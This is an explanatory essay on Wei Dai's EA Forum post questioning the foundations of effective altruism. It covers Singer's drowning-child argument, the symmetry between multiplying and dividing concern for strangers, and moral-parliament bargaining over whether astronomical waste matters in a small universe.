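# Wei Dai's "Questioning the Foundations of EA" and what it implies for longtermism and AI risk

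## The post and the ideas it questions

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It began around 2010 with a focus on charities that fight global poverty, and later expanded to include animal welfare and the long-term future of humanity. Wei Dai published *Questioning the Foundations of EA* on 27 August 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post is only a few paragraphs long and contains very little argument of its own. In it, Dai points readers to two older essays, "Shut Up and Divide?" and "Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?", and explains why people in EA might want to read them.

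In 1998 Dai proposed b-money, a design for an electronic currency that the original Bitcoin paper cites. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning from which EA took much of its vocabulary, Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation. Both linked essays first appeared there too. Dai wrote them before EA became a movement or shortly after, and guessed that many of its members had never come across them.

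Readers of the EA Forum gave the post 101 points, the site's measure of approval by vote, and left 21 comments. Both figures are from the tag page for the Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest*, a 2022 competition for writing that engages critically with EA's theory or work. The tag does not show that Dai entered the contest. The most popular posts on that page passed 400 points, so Dai's was only moderately popular. The commenters focused almost entirely on the first essay and hardly responded to the second, which bears more directly on the far future.

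*EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (28 Aug − 3 Sep 22’)* (2022), a digest of the two forums, also lists Dai as the author. Wil Perkins, another Forum user, did not write the post. Perkins argued in *EA is too New & Important to Schism* (2023) that the movement was too young to risk splitting into factions. In other Forum comments, Perkins objected to alarmist messaging about AI risk because it might provoke violence and discredit AI safety work, and reported not expecting very powerful AI to arrive soon.

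### Alexander's tower

Wei Dai wrote the post in response to a then-recent essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*. Alexander complains that critics of EA tend to attack details, like an atheist who rejects Christianity because one edition of the Bible has translation errors. A Christian could switch to another edition, and would wonder what the atheist's real objection was.

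Alexander pictures EA as a tower, with particular causes and institutions on the upper floors and, on the ground floor, the idea that people should give a regular share of their time or money to help others. Rejecting the top floor leaves the others intact, so on his view someone who thinks AI risk is stupid has a reason to ignore AI risk but not yet a reason to oppose effective altruism. The writer Freddie deBoer had complained that within minutes of looking EA up he found an argument for exterminating predators. Alexander answers that deBoer can go down a floor and oppose factory farming, and if that also seems odd, go down again and help poor people in developing countries, or people closer to home. Anyone who rejects every floor has an objection unrelated to predators.

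Alexander puts Peter Singer's drowning child scenario at the bottom and calls it "the core of effective altruism". The world is full of suffering, and money can relieve more of it than people tend to think. Alexander cites an estimate, which he calls controversial, that saving a life costs $5,000. Nobody could devote everything to others and stay sane, and people who give only when they feel like it will mostly forget. So Alexander recommends giving a fixed share of income, traditionally 10 percent, and using it to do as much good as possible. If the $5,000 figure is right, a person who earns $50,000 a year and gives a tenth of it saves about one life a year.

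Alexander adds that every other question about EA is less interesting than this basic one of moral obligation. Dai opens the post with that remark and treats it as an invitation to examine the question. Most of the critical posts from that summer deal with less basic matters, such as the cost model of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the movement's recruiting at elite universities, and its dependence on personal connections. Dai's first essay challenges the moral obligation itself. The second challenges a less basic part of EA, so a reader persuaded only by that essay could keep paying for malaria nets for Singer's reasons.

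### The drowning child

Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1972, in the wake of a famine in Bengal. Erik Hoel (2022), a critic of EA, quotes the central passage in *Why I am not an effective altruist*. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, although he will get his clothes muddy. Singer then says that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child or "a Bengali whose name I shall never know, ten thousand miles away". The full case has four premises:

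1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. Neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help changes this duty.
4. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving to relief organisations, and what they would give up matters far less.

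They therefore ought to give. Read strictly, the second premise requires them to keep giving until the next gift would mean sacrificing something as important as what it prevents. For most people, that is far more than a tenth of their income. Alexander's 10 percent is a convention people can live with, and it does not follow from Singer's premises.

Singer uses the pond to support the second premise. Nearly everyone feels that the man must wade in, and that feeling makes the general principle look obvious. The third premise extends the duty to people far away, about whom most of us feel very little. Hoel grants that the reasoning sounds very good, but objects that it leads to the "repugnant conclusion", on which an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one of people who are thriving. Dai objects to an earlier step. He asks what justifies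 Singer in treating the strong feeling about the pond as the guide, rather than the weak one about the rest of the world.

### Expected value and "shut up and multiply"

Dai wrote "Shut Up and Divide?" to argue against a slogan of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI. Only later did Dai come to see the post as a reply to Singer as well. Yudkowsky's slogan depends on two ideas.

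One is expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Circular Altruism" has a convenient example. Suppose that 500 people are in danger and there are two rescue plans. The first saves 400 of them for certain. The second has a 90 percent chance of saving all 500 and a 10 percent chance of saving nobody. If each life saved counts as one unit of value, the first plan is worth 400 and the second is worth

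0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 0 = 450.

The second plan has the higher expected value, but Yudkowsky observed that most people prefer the first. He also observed that they tend to switch when they hear the same plans described in terms of deaths, with 100 people certain to die under the first plan and a 90 percent chance that nobody dies under the second.

The other idea is scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about many victims as about a few. In a well-known study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at risk, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

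Yudkowsky's remedy is to "shut up and multiply", a play on "shut up and calculate", a physicists' motto about quantum mechanics. When feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers and lives depend on the answer, a person should set the feelings aside and multiply their concern for a single stranger by the number of people affected. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds should value saving 200,000 birds at $8,000, even if the larger number produces no stronger feeling.

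Dai's argument requires distinguishing expected value from multiplying, though the two are easily confused. The expected value formula takes the value of each outcome as given and weights it by probability. It doesn't specify how much worse a million deaths are than one, so a person could follow it and still consistently hold that a million deaths among strangers are only slightly worse than a single death. Multiplying adds the claim that value should rise in proportion to the number of people. Dai disputes only this added claim, pointing out that one could as well start from one's modest concern for humanity as a whole and divide it among everyone.

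### Longtermism and astronomical waste

The sums grow much larger when they include people who do not exist yet. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, made the case for it to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future*, which reached the New York Times bestseller list a few days before Dai's post. He argues that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be vast numbers of them, and that what we do now can make their lives better or worse.

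The philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked out an extreme version in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". The paper argues that stars are burning through energy that could support worthwhile lives, so every year that nobody uses it is a loss. For a cautious estimate, Bostrom supposed that settlers would be ordinary biological humans, about 10 billion to a star. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars and could then hold 10²³ people. On these figures, each second of delay in settling it loses roughly 10¹⁴ potential lives.

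Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything we do now could speed up or slow down space settlement by perhaps a few decades. A catastrophe that prevented settlement for good would lose that entire future. Bostrom calculated that cutting the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one percent of even a billion years is 10 million years. This is why longtermists give so much weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

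The calculation relies on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Someone who thinks that failing to bring people into existence wrongs nobody will not see 10¹⁴ lives a second as a loss of that size. Some longtermists are not total utilitarians and want to prevent extinction for other reasons, so the astronomical waste argument is only one of the arguments for longtermism.

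Dai's second essay is for people who find utilitarianism fairly credible but aren't sure of it. Such people face moral uncertainty, meaning they are unsure which moral theory is right. Dai describes a consideration about bargaining between moral theories that suggests they might be unwise to devote much to utilitarian projects in the universe we actually live in. If that is correct, the size of the numbers at stake does not settle how much effort the far future should get.

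### What Dai claimed for the arguments

Dai denied that the post's arguments were "knockdown arguments" against EA or against caring about astronomical waste, and reported still being very uncertain about morality. Dai thought there were probably counterarguments, either already in print or not yet thought of, and other relevant considerations that nobody had noticed. Dai gave one example, another essay called "Beyond Astronomical Waste", about what might be at stake outside our universe.

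Dai had not seen anyone else rediscover or refute the two arguments, but admitted to knowing little about academic philosophy, where either could have happened. The lack of known refutations is therefore weak evidence that the arguments are sound.

Dai brought them up again because many people in EA may trust its foundations too much, in part from never having heard these arguments. When a commenter took the first essay as a recommendation to stop caring about strangers, Dai answered that the point was an apparent symmetry between multiplying and dividing, and that the right response was to admit confusion and be uncertain. That is much easier to argue for than not helping strangers. A reader could accept the point of both essays and keep giving a tenth of their income to the same charities, as long as they were less sure than before that they had to.

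## Should concern for strangers be multiplied or divided?

"Shut Up and Divide?" grew out of a conversation about a murder trial. In December 2009 an Italian court convicted Amanda Knox, an American student, of killing her flatmate, though Italy's highest court cleared her in 2015. Many LessWrong users followed the case closely, and Dai asked one of them, komponisto, why it interested them so much. Dai then decided that Dai's own lack of interest was the odd thing, since people naturally get upset about a possible injustice.

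Dai's explanation was that he habitually did Yudkowsky's multiplication in reverse. Both had noticed their scope insensitivity and tried to make their feelings more rational. But Dai started from a limited concern for humanity and concluded that it was crazy to care much about a random individual, though he had probably never put it that way before. Both changes seemed to have worked, since Yudkowsky had devoted his life to humanity's future and Dai could skip the Knox story without a second thought.

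The argument that Dai published in February 2010 has five steps:

1. We care a good deal about a single stranger whose suffering we can see.
2. We care about humanity as a whole, but nowhere near billions of times as much.
3. If every stranger counts equally, our concern for all of them should equal the sum of our concern for each. Our actual feelings therefore don't fit together.
4. We can make them fit by raising our concern for humanity or by lowering our concern for the individual.
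5. Either change makes us consistent, so consistency gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

Multiplying therefore needs a further ethical principle to support it. Dai asks what that principle could be, and why our values should come from how we respond to one person's suffering rather than from our equally human failure to respond to the suffering of millions. Dai also mentions that we could leave both feelings as they are. Being a quirk of human psychology isn't necessarily a reason to change a feeling, since boredom is one too and few people would want to lose it.

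### A worked example

Suppose Anna has a million dollars and would spend $10,000 of it to save a stranger dying in front of her. Suppose also that she would spend $40,000 to save eight billion strangers on another planet, so that she and her family are not among those saved. At $10,000 each, she would spend as much on four strangers she met one after another as on all eight billion at once.

If she multiplies, she keeps the price for one stranger and corrects the price for all of them:

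$10,000 × 8,000,000,000 = $80 trillion.

She can't pay that. In practice, it means that she values saving each additional stranger as much as saving the first. If a life costs $5,000 to save, as in the estimate Scott Alexander cites, she should keep giving until giving another $5,000 would hurt as much as giving $10,000 would now.

If she divides, she keeps the price for everyone and corrects the price for one:

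$40,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = $0.000005.

At that rate, 2,000 strangers are together worth one cent to her, so she would have no reason to donate $5,000 unless it saved a billion people.

Every price in between is just as consistent. Anna could value each stranger at 22 cents and all of them at about $1.8 billion, which changes her two original figures by the same factor in opposite directions. Consistency therefore rules out very little besides her starting position.

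Money is an imperfect measure of concern because people can't give more than they have. If Anna offered her whole million to the other planet, dividing it would still leave each stranger with about a hundredth of a cent, but the million might reflect only the size of her savings. Dai's argument is based on feelings, which aren't limited by savings and still don't grow with the number of people.

Whether anyone should try to change those feelings is a separate matter. LessWrong's *Shut Up and Multiply*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky helped to edit, treats the slogan as a rule for decisions. It describes the skill of accepting a calculation that looks wrong when you can tell that your intuitions are probably at fault. It advises anyone who can't tell to do the calculation and then go with their gut. One LessWrong user has objected to Dai's essay on similar grounds, arguing that nobody is supposed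 to want to save a billion birds a billion times as much as one bird. On this view, we calculate because our feelings don't scale properly with large numbers, a problem that doesn't affect our concern for a single person.

This objection would favour multiplying if feelings about one person accurately measured how much that person matters, but it doesn't show that they do. Someone might be very good at judging whether to save a bird or get to an appointment on time and still care far too much, or too little, about birds. Arithmetic doesn't help Anna either, because she can apply it equally well to both of her prices.

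### What dividing does to the pond

*Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) describes Singer as claiming that distant suffering we could relieve places the same demands on us as the child in the pond. Dai can accept this, since both demands could be equally weak. Someone who divides concern reverses Singer's argument, starting from our weak concern for distant strangers and concluding that we feel too strongly about the child in the pond.

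A strict divider would then leave the child to drown, since cleaning muddy clothes costs more than $0.000005. Most people would take that as proof that dividing is wrong. Multiplying also has consequences that many people reject, such as giving away most of what they own, but I doubt the two are equally hard to accept.

Many people who give little to charity suspect they should give more, and almost nobody thinks it would be fine to walk past a child drowning in a pond.

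People can also feel nothing about a death and still judge it to be bad. Someone who reads about a famine and turns the page has not usually decided that those deaths are unimportant, and would probably say, if asked, that they are as bad as deaths next door. In Singer's pond case, we both feel distress at the child's drowning and judge it to be bad. Singer's first premise is that suffering and death are bad, which could be true no matter how little anyone cares. Dai's symmetry therefore threatens Singer's argument most if moral importance comes from our emotional responses. If it doesn't, dividing our concern weakens the intuitive support for Singer's principle but does not show that the principle is false.

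Anna could also stop treating strangers as equals. As one commenter on Dai's Forum post pointed out, a person can care more about some individuals than others without contradiction. She might give great weight to people she comes across and very little to everyone else. She would then still save the child in the pond without being committed to supporting distant charities, but she would have to reject Singer's premise that distance makes no difference.

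### Intuitions from small groups

The first commenter in the Forum thread appealed to evolution, arguing that our sense of caring developed when people could influence a few hundred others at most. The commenter thought that caring stops growing with the number of people at roughly that point, and concluded that we should extend the way we feel about small groups to our new circumstances.

Daniel Kirmani answered that this argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, we should have as many children as possible because the human sex drive is older than condoms, and drink all the corn syrup we can because our taste for sweet food is older than industrial farming. The same reasoning would also justify neo-Nazism, because bias against people who look different is older than global trade. The commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that we should lean towards a small-scale intuition when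 it conflicts with a large-scale one, and that Kirmani's examples involve no such conflict.

The narrower claim avoids the corn syrup problem but still faces Dai's objection. Early humans also dealt with neighbouring tribes, and they evolved to care much less about them, which led to raids and wars. One question raised in the thread was why contempt for outsiders shouldn't scale up too, if compassion for the in-group should. The commenter conceded that this was a good point. A stranger on another continent is more like a member of a neighbouring tribe than a member of one's own, so extending ancestral feelings faithfully might produce indifference or worse. Because evolution produced both compassion and hostility, the reply works only if we already have a reason to trust compassion more.

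### Wanting to care more

Another commenter admitted that much of the time their own behaviour shows no wish to help strangers, animals or future people. But they want to want to help, and sometimes make a personal sacrifice because of it. They could find no similar wish to care less, which gave multiplying an advantage, at least for them.

The same commenter admitted that they often ignored this when making the case for EA. They appealed to the other person's occasional desire to help strangers and suggested generalising it, but never suggested generalising the person's more common lack of interest. They thought it would be more honest to appeal to what people want to want, although that makes the conversation more complicated.

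This breaks the symmetry for anyone who has the wish, and it doesn't require moral facts independent of what people want. But it creates no obligation for people who lack the wish, and Singer's argument is meant to apply to them too. The wish also isn't always for more concern. Even the commenter who appealed to evolution thought dividing might help people stop caring too much about unimportant news.

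The wish to care more also doesn't specify how much more. Anna might wish she cared ten times as much about the other planet. If she did, she would spend $400,000 on it, which is still only $0.00005 per stranger. To reach the $80 trillion, she would have to want her concern to be strictly proportional to the number of people, and far fewer people want that than want to be somewhat kinder.

### Levelling up

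Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who is sympathetic to Singer's way of doing ethics, offered the most developed reply. He prefers to "level up" by raising concern for strangers to the level we know our friends deserve, whereas people often imagine that impartiality means caring as little about our friends as we do about strangers.

The argument starts from the observation that when we get to know someone, we usually come to care about them more and see better reasons to wish them well. Those reasons seem to lie in the person's own qualities, such as humour or courage, and not in their relationship to us. If so, the reasons existed before we noticed them. The best explanation for our indifference to strangers is then that we haven't yet seen the equally good reasons to care about them.

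Levelling up requires more than Yudkowsky's multiplication does. If Anna would spend $500,000 to save a close friend, the figure for eight billion people rises from $80 trillion to $4,000 trillion.

Dai replied that emotions don't seem to work like this. Dai's examples were that fathers care more about their own children, even ones they have never seen, than about strangers' children, and that many couples care less about each other as the years pass. Dai also cited the Cinderella effect, the finding that stepparents mistreat children more often than genetic parents do. Chappell answered that the argument was meant as a reasoned generalisation from the people we appreciate best, not as a complete account of emotion, and that our feelings may be too limited to level up at all. Chappell compared the argument to Thomas Nagel's claim that our own pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, including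 people who don't feel it.

Dai doubted that knowing someone has much effect on how much we care about them, and proposed a test. Someone you know, perhaps from work, is drowning in one pond, and a stranger is drowning in another that is slightly closer. You will never see either again. Dai asked for what fraction of the people you know you would instinctively run past the stranger to save them. Chappell said maybe 90 to 99 percent and was baffled by the question. Dai had expected the example to show that the effect is weak, and concluded that the two of them differed psychologically. Dai's own concern varied mostly with relationships, such as kinship or past help, which Dai explained by kin selection and the usefulness of allies.

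Chappell's number isn't decisive, since people might run to an acquaintance out of loyalty rather than because they have seen how admirable the acquaintance is. The unseen child is a harder case for Chappell, because the father can't be responding to any quality he has discovered. Chappell can still say that love for one's own child adds to the reasons everybody has, and that getting to know a person reveals some of those shared reasons. That is enough to break the symmetry, because failing to notice a reason is a mistake. But this reply assumes that reasons to care exist before anyone cares, and that closeness reveals them more often than it creates them. Dai asked for an argument that people would, on reflection, give up the part of their concern that depends on relationships, and the thread doesn't contain one.

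### Utopias and brain modification

The longest exchange began with a commenter who thought caring is a higher virtue than consistency, and that multiplying offers both while dividing offers only consistency. The commenter argued that people in an ideal world might still care more about their families, but none of them would be indifferent to suffering far away. The commenter concluded that Dai's symmetry would appeal only to someone with very strange ethical intuitions.

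Dai replied with a thought experiment in which 100 random people must choose how a machine will modify their brains. They can care much more about humanity in aggregate than about themselves, their families and their friends, care much less about strangers they come across, or stay as they are. Dai asked whether most would really choose the first. The commenter expected most to stay as they are, because brain modification is frightening, and almost nobody to choose to care less. The commenter also thought many people would accept a milder increase in concern for strangers. Nobody ran the survey, but this guess seems more plausible than an even split. Like the wish to care more, it supports a modest increase in concern rather than full multiplication.

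Dai also objected to inferring what individuals should do from what an ideal world would look like. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Wanting to live in a world where everyone cooperates is therefore not a reason to cooperate alone. The commenter answered that giving to charity is not a prisoner's dilemma, which seems right, since a malaria net protects a child whether or not anyone else donates. But Dai was criticising the inference from the world people want to how they should act. People might want to live among altruists because altruists would treat them well, and that is no reason for them to become altruists themselves.

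Dai then asked why the altruism of utopians should matter in itself. If a superintelligent AI gave less altruistic people the same quality of life, Dai would see no loss, because Dai cares altruistically about people's welfare, not their values. Dai added that people have imagined very different utopias, depending on their religion or ideology. The commenter held that love for people outside the family is a stable human value shared by nearly all religions and literatures. That may well be true, and it would count against dividing if widely shared ideals are evidence about what we should value. But many traditions that praise love of strangers also expect people to put their own families first, so the same evidence counts against strict multiplication.

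### Acting on the uncertainty

Dai defends uncertainty about whether to multiply or divide concern for strangers, rather than dividing it. Someone who accepts the essay therefore still has to decide what to do with their money, and the obvious method for deciding doesn't work.

Suppose Anna thinks multiplying and dividing are equally likely to be right. She could average the two prices for a stranger, $10,000 and $0.000005, and get about $5,000, so her doubts would only halve what she should be willing to give for a life. But she could instead average the number of strangers one of her dollars is worth, which is 0.0001 if multiplying is right and 200,000 if dividing is right. That average is about 100,000 strangers to the dollar, or $0.00001 per stranger.

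The problem remains even if Anna becomes more confident in multiplying. If the replies in the thread convinced her that multiplying was 90 percent likely to be right, the first method would give a value of $9,000 per stranger and the second $0.00005. The two methods use the same prices and probabilities, and differ only in whether they hold the value of a dollar or the value of a stranger fixed.

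## Is our universe too small for utilitarians to care about?

Anna's two averages conflict because she has no common scale for comparing multiplying with dividing. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way of handling moral uncertainty that doesn't need one. Dai starts from their proposal in a second essay, published on LessWrong in October 2014, and asks whether people who are only partly utilitarian should stop caring about astronomical waste in our universe.

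### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asks the reader to imagine that each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to how likely the reader thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the reader does what the parliament decides.

Suppose someone gives egoism a 90 percent chance of being right and total utilitarianism 10 percent. Under majority rule, the 90 egoist delegates could ignore the 10 utilitarian ones. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that an option with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of winning, which gives the egoists a reason to make concessions. The option with the most votes actually always wins, so the person never has to act on a less popular option by chance.

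Bostrom thought this person would live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risk. The utilitarian delegates would give up their say on most matters to get their way on the one they cared about most. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly correct.

### Tom and Eve

Dai noticed that delegates could also trade votes in one possible universe for votes in another. People once thought our universe might support unlimited computation, and so perhaps unlimited lives. By 2014 the best guess was that it could perform only about 10¹²⁰ operations before it stopped supporting life.

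In Dai's example, Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. Both think there is a 50 percent chance that their universe can perform at most 10¹²⁰ operations and a 50 percent chance that it can perform at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be vast.

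| | Small universe | Vast universe | Expected change in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | −$1,000,000 | +$100,000 | −$450,000 |
| Eve | +$1,000,000 | −$100,000 | +$450,000 |

Eve expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 = $450,000. Tom expects to lose the same amount, but he cares about what the money can do. If a dollar does *v* units of good in the small universe and *V* in the vast one, he gains whenever

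0.5 × 100,000 × *V* > 0.5 × 1,000,000 × *v*,

which means whenever *V* is more than ten times *v*. If a dollar improves the odds of a good future by about the same amount in both universes, the condition holds easily. It would still hold if the vast universe were unlikely. At a probability of 1 percent, a dollar would have to do 990 times as much good there, which is nothing next to the difference between 10¹²⁰ and 3^^^3.

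Dai concludes that a moral parliament would have made similar deals. The delegates who cared about astronomical waste would have traded away their votes on what to do in the kind of universe we seem to live in, so the other delegates would now control what we do. In Bostrom's example, the 10 utilitarian delegates would also have given up the donations to existential risk research.

### What the utilitarians would have to pay

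Tom and Eve could have agreed on very different terms. At even odds, Eve gains from any deal in which Tom gives up more than she does. If the utilitarians can get votes in exchange for little, they don't have to trade away everything.

Suppose the utilitarians have 90 seats out of 100 and the other delegates value a vote equally in both universes. The others have only 10 vast-universe votes to trade. If they accept 11 small-universe votes in return, the utilitarians keep 79 and still control the small universe. Dai's conclusion requires the others to demand more small-universe votes than that.

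The best-known theory of bargaining suggests that they would. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies a formula by the mathematician John Nash. The formula takes each theory's gain from a proposed deal compared with no deal, raises it to the power of the theory's probability, and multiplies the results. It selects the deal with the highest product.

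Suppose that the utilitarians and the egoists have 50 seats each and that, without a deal, each side keeps half the votes in both universes. The utilitarians lose almost nothing by their own standards when they give up the small universe, so the formula has them give up all of it. If they end up with a share *s* of the votes in the vast universe, their gain is proportional to *s* − 0.5. The egoists' expected gain is

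0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × (*s* − 0.5) = 0.5 × (1 − *s*).

The product is highest when *s* is 0.75, so the utilitarians get three quarters of the votes in the vast universe and none in ours. With 90 seats, they would get all 10 of the other side's votes in the vast universe and still give up all of their own in ours.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the starting point for the bargain, meaning what happens without a deal, is unclear because the theories aren't really negotiating. They consider the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery that picks one theory to determine everything, and doing nothing. In the 50–50 case, starting from the worst outcome would give the utilitarians all of the vast universe instead of three quarters, but still nothing in ours. So Dai's conclusion depends less on the starting point than one might expect.

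### A deal nobody made

No such bargain took place. Dai still seemed to care about astronomical waste, even when pretending to be certain that the universe was small. Dai's explanation was that either the parliament hadn't been active at the time or its delegates hadn't been smart enough to trade.

People usually aren't bound by a deal they would have made but didn't. Someone who would have bought fire insurance can't claim after a fire, and doesn't owe premiums if there is no fire. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses real deals much like Tom and Eve's. In one, Beth pays Bill if space resources come into private ownership by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they don't. Both can gain because Bill gets more value than Beth does from owning a large amount of resources. But they have to agree before they know what will happen, since afterwards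 whoever would have to pay has no reason to agree.

Dai's updateless decision theory treats such cases differently. LessWrong users often illustrate it with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin, tells you that it came up tails, and asks for $100. Had it come up heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying now gets you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. By the same reasoning, the utilitarian delegates should hand over their votes now that the universe has turned out small.

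The two cases differ because the predictor really would have paid on heads, whereas the utilitarians have to assume that the egoist side of the same person would have kept a promise it never made. Someone who doubts that has little reason to honour the utilitarians' half of the deal. One commenter on Dai's essay thought the doubt was justified, because people who make huge sacrifices in their standard of living often become less productive. This limits how much the egoist side could give, but it doesn't rule out a deal, because even a modest donation would be worth a great deal to the utilitarians in a vast universe, where so much more is at stake.

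The same commenter asked why anyone needs hypothetical deals, since a philanthropist who splits a budget between present and future people would shift towards the future on learning that the universe was vast, and towards the present on learning that it was small. That is true, but the shift could be tiny. Even Bostrom's cautious estimate of how many people our galactic neighbourhood could support is so large that a total utilitarian would still put the future first, so only the deal takes away nearly all of the utilitarian side's influence.

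It is also unclear how much ignorance we should imagine. Someone who learned cosmology before thinking about ethics was never in Tom's position. If they should honour the deal anyway, they should presumably honour other deals they would have made under greater ignorance. An egoist who didn't know whether they would be born rich or poor might well have agreed that the rich should support the poor. Hypothetical deals could then weaken the case for protecting the far future while strengthening the case for giving to poor people now.

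Dai knew of no specific argument against updateless reasoning here, but thought the conclusion was counterintuitive and the theory might be wrong. Nobody had worked out what the theory implies for humans. That seems to me a good reason not to give up a long-held concern because of this argument alone.

### If the universe might still be vast

Dai's question assumes we know that our universe is small, but we don't know that for certain. In the comments, one reader guessed that most physicists would put the chance of an infinite universe well above one in 10,000. Another replied that the accelerating expansion of space would still put most of an infinite universe out of reach. An infinite universe helps Tom only if people can use its resources or affect what happens there.

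Any remaining chance that the universe is vast makes a big difference to the deal, because a donation made today can't be limited to one possible universe. If it lowers the risk of extinction, it does so whether the universe is small or vast. Utilitarian delegates who had sold all their small-universe votes would still want to make that donation, because it might protect a vast future. The other delegates would object that the universe is probably small and that they had bought the right to decide what happens in it. The original bargain doesn't settle this dispute, since Tom and Eve were to pay only after learning the facts.

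The remaining chance therefore gives the utilitarians a reason to care about our future again, but that reason depends on a small probability of an enormous payoff. The remaining chance also lets them keep trading. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discussed such trades in the podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). She later agreed that longtermists would trade all their influence for influence in ever larger universes only if the expected size of the universe were infinite, an assumption that Tom's single trade doesn't need.

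### Whether the delegates should trade at all

The easiest way to avoid Dai's conclusion is to forbid trades between universes. Dai became more sceptical of the moral parliament after thinking about this, but saw a problem with forbidding trade, because without it people can end up choosing one option when every theory they find credible ranks another at least as high.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example unrelated to cosmology. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but gives far more weight to reducing extinction risk, while common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless but gives far more weight to not killing. If Jenny takes the decisions separately,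 she should toss a coin for each under the Nash formula. If she takes them together, each theory concedes the decision that matters less to it, so she lets the two die and donates to reducing extinction risk.

The authors consider it a drawback that the formula's advice depends on how Jenny groups her decisions. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same difficulty as a dilemma. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time misses trades that would benefit every side. Settling a whole lifetime of decisions at once would include all those trades, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. As a compromise, Newberry and Ord recommend consulting the parliament about reasonably well-defined choices with significant moral stakes.

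Dai's bargain needs something close to the lifetime version, because the delegates must agree on what to do in two possible universes before they know which is real. Delegates who met only when someone had $1,000 to donate would never consider it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a "moral marketplace" that gives each theory a share of the person's resources to spend or trade. If a utilitarian with a 10 percent share of the $1,000 entered the market after learning that the universe was small, nobody could offer them influence in a vast one. They would keep their $100, which they could spend on the far future.

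Limiting the agenda in this way avoids Dai's conclusion but does not recover the missed trades. This problem is not limited to parliaments. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that several methods that avoid comparing value between theories can recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices.

The main alternative to bargaining is to maximise expected choiceworthiness by scoring each option under each moral theory and averaging the scores, weighted by the theories' probabilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of this. But it requires the common scale that Anna lacked, and on some scales even a slight belief in total utilitarianism would make the far future outweigh everything else. Bostrom and Ord designed their parliament partly to prevent one theory from dominating in this way.

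Five years after the essay appeared, philosophers had barely addressed Dai's question. In a 2019 Forum thread, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Dai called it a central open problem for the parliament and for moral uncertainty in general, and found it strange that so little had been written about it. One reply suggested giving all the delegates the same discount rate, so that none cared less than the others about the future. That might stop Eve from giving up her share of a vast future for so little. But an egoist who expects to live only 80 years has little use for 3^^^3 operations at any discount rate, so a trade would still be possible.

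### Larger universes

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai acknowledged that a total utilitarian might reject the earlier argument, and suggested that such a person look for value outside our universe.

For example, we might be living in a simulation run in a much richer universe. Dai thought this likely if the physicist Max Tegmark is right that every mathematical structure exists, since many of those structures would contain simulations of our universe. Our descendants might escape by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. The simulators might let them out, from altruism or because they wanted company. Even without escaping, we might affect a larger universe if beings there could work out what we would decide and acted on the answer.

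If decisions made here can affect vast universes, the utilitarian side of the bargain would have a claim to control those decisions, because it gave up its share of this universe in exchange for influence in vast ones. Utilitarians might care little about filling our galaxy with happy people but still want our civilisation to survive long enough to find out whether it can affect anything larger.

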